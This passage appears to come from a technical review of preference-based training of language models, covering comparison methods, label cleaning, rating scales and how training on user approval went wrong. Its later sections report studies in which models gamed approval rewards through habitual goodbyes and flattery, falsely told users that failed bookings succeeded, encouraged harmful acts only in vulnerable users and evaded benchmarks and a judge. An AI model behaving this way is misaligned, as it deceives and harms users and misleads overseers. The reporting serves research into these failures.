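The results also show that a response that won its comparison is not always better than one that lost on a different prompt. When annotators compared such pairs, they failed to prefer the winner in 48% of cases and preferred the loser in 19%. Most tests of KTO split each comparison into a "good" and a "bad" response, and many of those labels would be wrong on a scale shared by all prompts.

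DPO cannot use comparisons across prompts directly, because Z(x) differs between the two prompts and no longer cancels. Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) treats the prompt and response as a single text and minimises the average of

−log σ(β·log(π_θ(x_w,y_w)/π_ref(x_w,y_w)) − β·log(π_θ(x_l,y_l)/π_ref(x_l,y_l)))

where w marks the preferred text and l the rejected one. If the prompts are the same, their probabilities cancel and the loss is DPO's. If they differ, the KL-penalised objective over whole texts still has only one normalising constant, C, which cancels for any pair. Its solution satisfies

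β·log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) = V*(x) − β·log C

The change in the prompt's probability therefore acts as a value function. Prompts that allow good responses become more likely, and the model's probabilities for responses can then account for difficulty.

The researchers used JPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on both ordinary comparisons and comparisons across prompts. JPO beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on open-ended dialogue, in win rate against the datasets' own answers. JPO had twice as much feedback as DPO in this test, but it still beat DPO by 4.2 points on summaries when trained on a mixture of the same total size as DPO's data. JPO worked about as well on comparisons across prompts alone, so developers could apply it to a log with one response per prompt. However, ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so part of the gain may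 reflect ChatGPT's preferences.

People found some of these comparisons harder. On summaries, human annotators agreed 62% of the time when the prompts were different and 69% when the prompt was the same. The task may make little sense when the prompts are very different. The researchers give the example of comparing a reply about cooking fried rice, which should be helpful, with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, which should be a refusal.

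### Wrong labels in comparisons

When a person clicks on the wrong response in a pair, DPO pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction. DPO weights each pair by σ(−g), where g is the scaled implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This weight approaches 1 as the label contradicts the model more strongly, so the worst mislabelled pairs can have the most influence.

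*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, which multiplies each pair's usual influence by σ(g)^γ, where σ(g) is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. With the default γ = 2, a pair keeps 81% of its influence if that probability is 90%, but only 1% if it is 10%. The paper proves that a flipped label's influence approaches zero as the label contradicts the model more strongly, and that DPO and four of its variants lack this property. KTO's flattening loss serves a similar purpose, and both methods risk ignoring a correct label to which the model gives a low probability.

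Hölder-DPO can also use the trained model to find suspect pairs. It estimates the share of wrong labels from the probabilities the model assigns to the recorded preferences, then marks that share of the data, starting with the least probable pairs. On a film-review dataset with 40% of the labels deliberately flipped, it estimated that 24% were wrong, and 93% of the pairs it marked had been flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% but lowered this precision to 83%.

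On Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of human comparisons, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. After the researchers removed the pairs it flagged and retrained, every method they tested improved, as judged by GPT-4. Plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

The 25% figure is approximate because the estimate depends on γ and assumes that correct labels fit a single scale of quality. It also includes pairs that would be poor training examples whichever response was labeled as preferred. When Fujisawa and colleagues read the removed examples, they often found a harmful request that the model should have refused and two responses that both supplied the information.

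This may explain why removing suspect comparisons generally works better than reversing them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The best method overall removed a pair if most of six public reward models contradicted its recorded label. The table shows the average score that another reward model gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after DPO.

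| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

In a sample of 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, Yeh and Li found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. The responses were often generic or invented, so people had little basis for choosing between them. Reversing labels also made some correct human labels wrong.

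The scores may exaggerate the benefit of removal, since the reward model that produced them may score responses similarly to the six reward models used to select the data. GPT-4o separately judged a sample of the responses and also favoured the models trained on the cleaned data.

Cleaning helped KTO less. Its score rose by 0.36 on Anthropic-HH, barely changed on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and fell by 0.46 on PKU-SafeRLHF. This may be because KTO already gives little weight to examples that conflict strongly with the rest. Without cleaning, DPO scored higher than KTO on all four datasets. This favours using comparisons when developers already have them, though the binary labels again came from splitting comparison pairs.

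### What a longer scale adds

Suppose 60% of people approve of each of two replies, but reactions to one are mostly mild while the other divides people into enthusiasts and strong opponents. A five-point scale can show this difference, unlike a binary one. It can also separate answers that narrowly fail from very bad ones, as the medical checklist did with several yes-or-no marks per answer.

A finer rating scale helps only if the learner uses the extra detail. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers converted the same answers to five-point and binary scales. They used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict how the other 19 had answered.

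They compared two ways of combining the workers' answers. The first averaged them and moved the result towards the usual pattern. The second used a small neural network, trained on other questions, to predict the wider group's answers from the individual workers' answers. With binary answers, the network needed about 17 workers to match the average of 18. It needed 44% fewer workers than the average did on the five-point scale, and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale.

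The average loses detail because it handles one threshold at a time. To estimate how many people would rate a reply 3 or lower, it counts only how many raters did, so a 1 and a 3 have the same effect. A network can instead account for a rater's usual harshness and treat that person's 3 as a sign that others would give a 4.

Kagrecha and colleagues point out that many published RLHF pipelines collect ratings of how much better one response is, but train the reward model only on which response was preferred. For a dataset of 10,000 items with 20 five-point ratings each, they estimate that the network would need 14 ratings per item instead of 20 on a loss closer to the one RLHF uses. Training the network would require 20 extra ratings on each of 1,000 items, so the total would fall from 200,000 ratings to 160,000.

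This saving would be hard to achieve with ordinary product feedback. In the experiment, the same workers answered every question, which let the network learn their habits. Chatbot users mostly judge different replies, so a reply rarely gets more than one rating. The study was also about opinions on social questions, not the quality of a model's answers.

Single ratings on a longer scale are imprecise too. In the Alpaca study, one person's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average, so a 6 from one user and a 5 from another are weak evidence that the first response is better. A longer scale is most useful when several people rate the same response, or when one person rates many responses.

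### Turning comparisons back into binary rewards

Developers sometimes have comparisons between clips but want to use an algorithm that needs a reward for each action. They usually fit a reward model. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes giving every action in the preferred clip a reward of +1 and every action in the rejected clip −1.

They prove that these labels, +1 for each step of the chosen clip and −1 for each step of the other, explain the comparisons best if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the same action in the same situation never appears twice in the data. The predicted preference depends on the difference between the clips' total rewards, and the prediction fits the recorded choice better the further the chosen clip's total is above the other's. For two clips of 20 steps, the difference is largest when the chosen clip totals 20 and the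 other −20. The proof concerns only how well the rewards explain the comparisons, so the steps of a worse clip would still be labeled +1 if a person had chosen it by mistake.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking or running robots. A program generated the preferences from the true rewards, with some randomness. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots, where about 100 is expert performance.

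| Recorded data | True rewards | Binary labels | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of expert and mediocre behaviour | 99 | 100 | 84 |
| Mediocre behaviour | 79 | 54 | 53 |
| Recordings from an agent still in training | 77 | 42 | 32 |

Binary labels did better than the reward model in seven of the nine combinations of robot and data. They matched the true rewards when the data included expert behaviour, but almost halved performance relative to the true rewards on recordings from an agent in training, the kind of data where learners most need guidance.

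The method works because the researchers paired clips at random from the whole dataset. Good clips usually win these comparisons, so a learner that generalises across similar actions gets more +1 labels for good behaviour. Comparisons of two chatbot replies to the same prompt lack this advantage. If both replies fail, one still gets +1, and other pairs can correct that label only if the learner links the failure to the same one in other replies.

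### Separate labels for quality and safety

When two responses are both unsafe, a comparison can identify the better one, and binary labels can mark both as unsafe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback. People compare clips of behaviour by how well they accomplish the task, and separately label each clip as safe or unsafe.

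Their method, PreSa, fits the policy to the comparisons with a loss like DPO's, subject to the condition

average of σ(ℓ·(s − z)) ≥ δ

Here ℓ is 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one, s is the clip's scaled implicit reward summed over its steps, and z is the average of s over the recorded clips. The left side measures how reliably the policy's own probabilities separate safe clips from unsafe ones. While this measure is below δ, training gives the safety labels more weight. The safety part closely resembles KTO, including its shared reference point.

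The researchers tested PreSa with real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Evaluators judged 85% of its behaviour safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on comparisons of overall performance, and rated PreSa higher for completing the task. The test was small, with 10 drives for each of three training runs per task.

Some simulations with automatic feedback also merged safety and preference into one bit, so a clip counted as good only if it was both safe and preferred. This produced very low rewards, partly because some clips labelled good accomplished little and had only narrowly beaten a worse clip. A safe clip that lost its comparison also got the same label as a dangerous one. In one group of tasks, the merged label did not even produce safe behaviour on average, whereas PreSa did.

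A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply mixes the same kinds of information. The experiments did not involve language models, but they support asking for a separate safety label when harm matters more than small differences in quality.

### When new responses help

Better labels cannot add responses that the log lacks. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied when a model benefits from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model during training. A reward model fitted to the original comparisons scored the new responses, so the extra sampling required no new human labels.

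The researchers first built problems in which they knew the true reward. In one, the best responses were the shortest ones, which the reference model rarely produced. In another, the best response had about 203 tokens, the average length in the data. A third also rewarded short responses, but the researchers shortened 95% of the recorded responses, so the data was unlike what the reference model wrote.

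They then varied how often the model generated new responses. Each update used 64 responses, but the model wrote between 64 and 256 at a time, so larger sets were partly out of date by the time training used them. On the task that rewarded short responses, generating responses more often improved the model faster, and the advantage was larger when the data differed from the reference model's output. On the task that rewarded average length, how often the model generated responses made little difference.

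A calculation with rounds of training shows why. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are good, each round multiplies the odds of a good response by 7.4 (as the exact solution does with β = 0.5), and the improved model becomes the next reference. Among 1,000 responses per round, the number of good ones is

10, 69, 355, 803

If half of the responses are good at the start, the numbers are 500, 881 and 982, so the first log already contains plenty of good examples. In the harder case, a team that keeps training on the original log has the same ten good responses however long it trains.

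Fresh responses can help even without new labels. If a reward model has learned to score shorter responses higher, and the policy produces one shorter than any in the log, the model can score it higher still.

The result also held when Tajwar and colleagues ran a more realistic test, training a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on general instructions and scoring it with a reward model of human preferences. Reusing samples a few times was often harmless. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, because it discards samples that have become too unlike the current model's output. Imitating the best of several samples worked better with two updates per sample but got worse with many more.

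Lowering the probability of bad responses helped in the same situations as fresh sampling, and the two worked best together. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to how quickly each method moves probability. Imitation trains the model to cover all the good responses, while the other two methods can concentrate probability on some of them.

Later experiments have weakened the case for strictly fresh data. Ritter and colleagues (2026) matched a version of GRPO using two fixed sets of programs. Le Roux and colleagues (2025) made old answers usable with their taper, and Sakhi and colleagues (2026) used a lower baseline to do the same, which means some of the harm once blamed on old data came from loss functions poorly suited to it.

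These newer results still depend on favourable data. Programs graded the answers, the researchers knew which model had written each one, and the models solved many of the problems at least occasionally. Recorded data are enough when good responses are already fairly common and the loss accounts for where each response came from. If the recorded data contain almost no successes, collecting a second round will probably help more than further work on the loss.

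In long tasks, new attempts also record the unfamiliar situations that the current policy reaches, as in RECAP's repeated rounds.

New human judgements may follow a different standard from the old ones, as with the virtual dog. Comparing a new reply with an old one on the same prompt avoids this, since one person judges both at the same time.

### Choosing a remedy

In the JPO paper, human labels for 2,000 comparisons cost $720, or 36 cents per comparison with two annotators each. Some comparisons were between responses to the same prompt, and others were between responses to different prompts. ChatGPT's labels cost about 0.2 cents each. The other human labelling costs below depend mainly on how many responses people have to read.

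| Remedy | Difficulty it addresses | What it leaves unsolved | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons within a prompt | Prompt difficulty, ties between failures | Both responses may be bad | A second response, and people read both |
| Comparisons across prompts | One response per prompt, ties between failures | Very different requests are hard to compare | People read two prompts and two responses |
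| Removing suspect comparisons | Wrong labels, pairs of bad responses | Unusual but correct preferences may disappear | No new labels, but less data |
| Longer rating scales | The order of failures and of successes | Prompt difficulty, differences between raters | One rating per response, but several raters for reliable detail |
| Comparisons plus safety labels | Unsafe responses that win comparisons | Behaviour missing from the log | A comparison and two extra safety labels per pair |
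| New responses scored by a reward model | Good behaviour missing from the log | Errors in the reward model | No new human labels, but more computing |
| New responses judged by people | Missing behaviour, errors in the reward model | Standards that change between rounds | New human labels in every round |

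## What happens when models are trained on user approval

Training on user approval can fail in two ways. The model may learn the approval label poorly, for example because training treats missing feedback as disapproval. It may also learn the label well and get more approval with replies that help users less. Better reward models, losses and baselines help with the first problem but can worsen the second, because they make the model better at finding whatever users approve of.

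### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they trained Meta's chatbot, a live product, on user approval. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (RLUF), takes its reward from the classifier they had trained on a million examples to predict hearts, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. If a new user's share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

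The researchers first tested whether the classifier could predict how users would react. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average classifier score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. But Meta had not trained any of these versions directly to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the scores stay reliable once a model is trained to raise them.

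The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models. One predicted which response expert annotators would find more helpful, one penalised unsafe responses, and the third was the heart classifier. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users.

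| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate version's gain is just under 1% to 19%. Both calculations assume that prompts are independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many.

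Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because a score fitted to comparisons has no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, if the helpfulness model is well calibrated.

The model got some of its hearts by saying goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The classifier learned this pattern correctly, and training made the model say goodbye habitually. The aggressive version replied to each of one user's gibberish messages with a new farewell, and both heart-trained versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased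 most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, so it did little to discourage cheerful but false responses.

It also gave low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so Han and colleagues kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point. For the goodbyes, they suggest that future work could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

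### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

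OpenAI blames this reward only partly. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs ratings "likely" amplified the shift, and memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

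*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the April update's sycophancy on too much weight given to exchanges that users had liked. However, it also reports that the chief executive said the March version, which OpenAI restored, was too sycophantic as well. The reward based on thumbs ratings was added only in the April update, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Those ratings may still have contributed earlier, because OpenAI says it already used them to teach its models. Measuring the new reward's share would require a training run that dropped it and kept the other changes, and none of these accounts describes one.

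The release tests missed the problem for two reasons. The offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The live test measured users' reactions through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users who tried the update liked it. Their approval was weak evidence of quality because the model had just been trained to win the same kind of approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

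By Sunday, April 27, the company had enough evidence to change the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### People rate the flattering reply higher

People may approve of replies that leave them worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. They set up half of the chatbots to affirm what the person had done and half to disapprove. People who talked to the affirming chatbot were afterwards 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

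Nobody checked who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some of the participants may have been right to feel vindicated. Two further experiments avoided this problem by having 1,605 participants imagine themselves in situations where an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on judgement were larger, and people again preferred the affirming reply. But none of the experiments had a neutral chatbot for comparison, so they don't show how people would rate a tactful reply that takes no side. All the participants lived in the United States.

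The finding matters for binary labels because affirming the user causes both the harm and the thumbs-up. Collecting more ratings would only measure the preference for affirmation more precisely. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they are unlikely to correct for the flattery when they rate its replies.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the KL-penalised objective does with such a preference. Suppose a user states a false belief, and let a be the share of the reference model's replies that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. Under the best policy, the odds of agreement are

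(m₁/m₀) · a/(1 − a)

Agreement therefore becomes more common whenever m₁ exceeds m₀, and their ratio can be large even if raters have only a mild preference. For example, the reward might be the predicted approval rate, with 60% for every agreeing reply and 50% for every correcting one. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 40% of the time when β = 0.1 and 65% when β = 0.05. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the best policy agrees 2.7% of the time when β = 0.1, so a model that starts out very likely to correct the user is much safer to train on the same ratings.

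Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this bias, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They instructed a model to write 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

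Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from increasing, which is to subtract β·log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example with β = 0.1, the correction is 0.1, equal to the gap in approval, and agreement stays at 20%. Applying the correction requires reliably detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false. They did not train a model with it.

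One conjecture is that sycophancy increases when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour replies that agree with it. This applies directly to thumbs ratings, since chatbot users always judge replies to their own prompts.

### How much agreement comes from human feedback

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three existing sets of human comparisons. A language model graded how strongly each response validated the user. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

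| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Users of the comparison site rewarded agreement with bad moral claims far more than the other groups did, but across all claims the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the site's users did. The datasets contain different prompts and responses, so the type of judge may not explain the differences. The figures also don't test the conjecture about prompt authors, because the study doesn't compare judges who wrote the prompts with judges who didn't. In all three sets, people preferred agreement with valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct.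 Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support a general preference for flattery, although a model could still learn from the valid cases that agreement is rewarded and then agree with invalid claims too.

These figures come from comparisons, in which the judge sees two responses. A user who gives an agreeable reply a thumbs-up often hasn't seen an alternative that corrects them, so the preference for agreement could be stronger in ratings of single responses, though the study doesn't test this.

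Much of the sycophancy may exist before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models scored between 59% and 78% on a test of giving up correct answers under pressure before any fine-tuning.

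This is good evidence that removing thumbs ratings would not by itself produce a candid model. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are harmless, because these models' preference stage used DPO or a related method on prepared comparisons rather than repeated training on live approval. The formula from Shapira and colleagues also suggests that the two explanations can combine. If fine-tuning on examples leaves a model that agrees half the time, the same 10-point gap in approval raises that rate to 73% with β = 0.1.

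Models trained with AI judges instead of user approval can also learn to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with AI judges that scored its replies for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when it was trained with judges that favoured the opposite of each value. The researchers chose 20 values that they expected to produce this effect, so the gap is not an estimate for ordinary AI feedback.

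They also found that 14 existing models inappropriately agreed more often when a short profile of the user preceded the question. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

### Learning which users to mislead

A model that can tell users apart can treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users and rate the replies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with repeated rounds of KTO, each on new conversations that the simulated users had rated especially good or bad.

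In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. The model had ordinary safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them. The model also learned to endorse extreme political views and to leave out the risks of actions users were considering.

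In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It also did this when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective explains why a small minority of users is enough for a model to learn to encourage them harmfully. The best policy for a prompt depends on the rewards for that prompt, not on the share of users who send similar prompts. That share affects only how much evidence the learner gets. Suppose sensible advice earns approval from 60% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement earns it from 5% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sensible advice earns 59.2% approval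 overall, and giving the vulnerable users encouragement instead raises this to 60.6%. Training favours the second policy, and a developer who looks only at average approval sees a small improvement.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Training on the 2% mixture left the model's scores unchanged, because the benchmarks didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. When the researchers let a trained model reason before it replied, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

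Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed in human comparisons about helpfulness and safety, split into good and bad examples. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, while the model's benchmark scores improved. A developer could have taken it for a safer model.
- They had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of four versions was clearly best. In the booking task, the veto stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, and it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

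The veto worked poorly partly because the judge missed subtle manipulation. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

These results show how quickly a model can learn a harmful strategy once feedback rewards it, but not how often real people give such feedback. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they describe one, in which harmful actions always lead to a good experience, as unrealistic. The size of the vulnerable group is also uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is far below 2%, though other users may also reward bad advice.

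Using paid annotators offers some protection against exploitation. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

### How developers now use the signal

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when live tests look good. It has since said that it changed how it uses feedback and is developing ways to measure long-term usefulness, as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. For conversations about mental distress, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, including clinicians, and reports that an October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

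Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also tested it on real, anonymised conversations with the previous model. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation, then automatically labelled the results for safety-relevant behaviour. This kind of test can include users whom a benchmark leaves out, but it can only count the behaviours its labels cover.

None of these statements includes how much weight thumbs ratings now have in training. Han and colleagues are a rare exception in publishing their weights, 0.1 and 0.3, and they found that adjusting such weights was an effective way to limit the goodbyes.

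Long-term satisfaction may not be a safe replacement if companies measure it by whether people return. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to the chatbot that had distorted their judgement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update were also more likely to come back daily, and OpenAI later set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of 2025. Ratings collected later would be more informative. A developer who rates a function after running it can report a failure that wasn't visible at first, and someone asked to rate relationship advice a month after receiving it knows how the conversation with the other person went.

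### Expert raters do not speak for users either

The usual alternative to training on user approval is training on other people's approval. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators apply researchers' guidelines, which may not match users' priorities. Users also often know whether a reply about an error message fixed their program, while an annotator rating that reply doesn't. They ask about things the guidelines don't cover, and their ratings cost almost nothing to collect.

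The GPT-4o episode is evidence both for and against this argument. OpenAI's experts had not listed sycophancy as something to look for, and the company's offline tests did not measure it. Users complained about it within days. The live test had recorded their reactions to individual replies, but they were complaining about a pattern across many replies, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot express.

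User approval is therefore more reliable for some questions than for others. Users can judge whether a reply was clear, whether its tone suited them, and whether its code ran when they tried it. They are poor judges of facts they cannot check, actions they cannot see, and praise of themselves. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so companies have reason to read complaints even if they don't train on approval.

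Using the ratings only to compare finished models is also less risky than training on them. The heart classifier predicted live reactions well across ten models that had not been trained to score well on it, and Han and colleagues recommend it as a check before release, alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The risk grows if a team repeatedly chooses the highest-scoring version, because this also rewards flattery, though more slowly than training does.

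Choosing annotators more carefully could help reduce flattery. In the Community Alignment dataset, which sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, annotators showed almost no preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed these choices but did not train a model on them, so it is unknown whether such a model would flatter people less.
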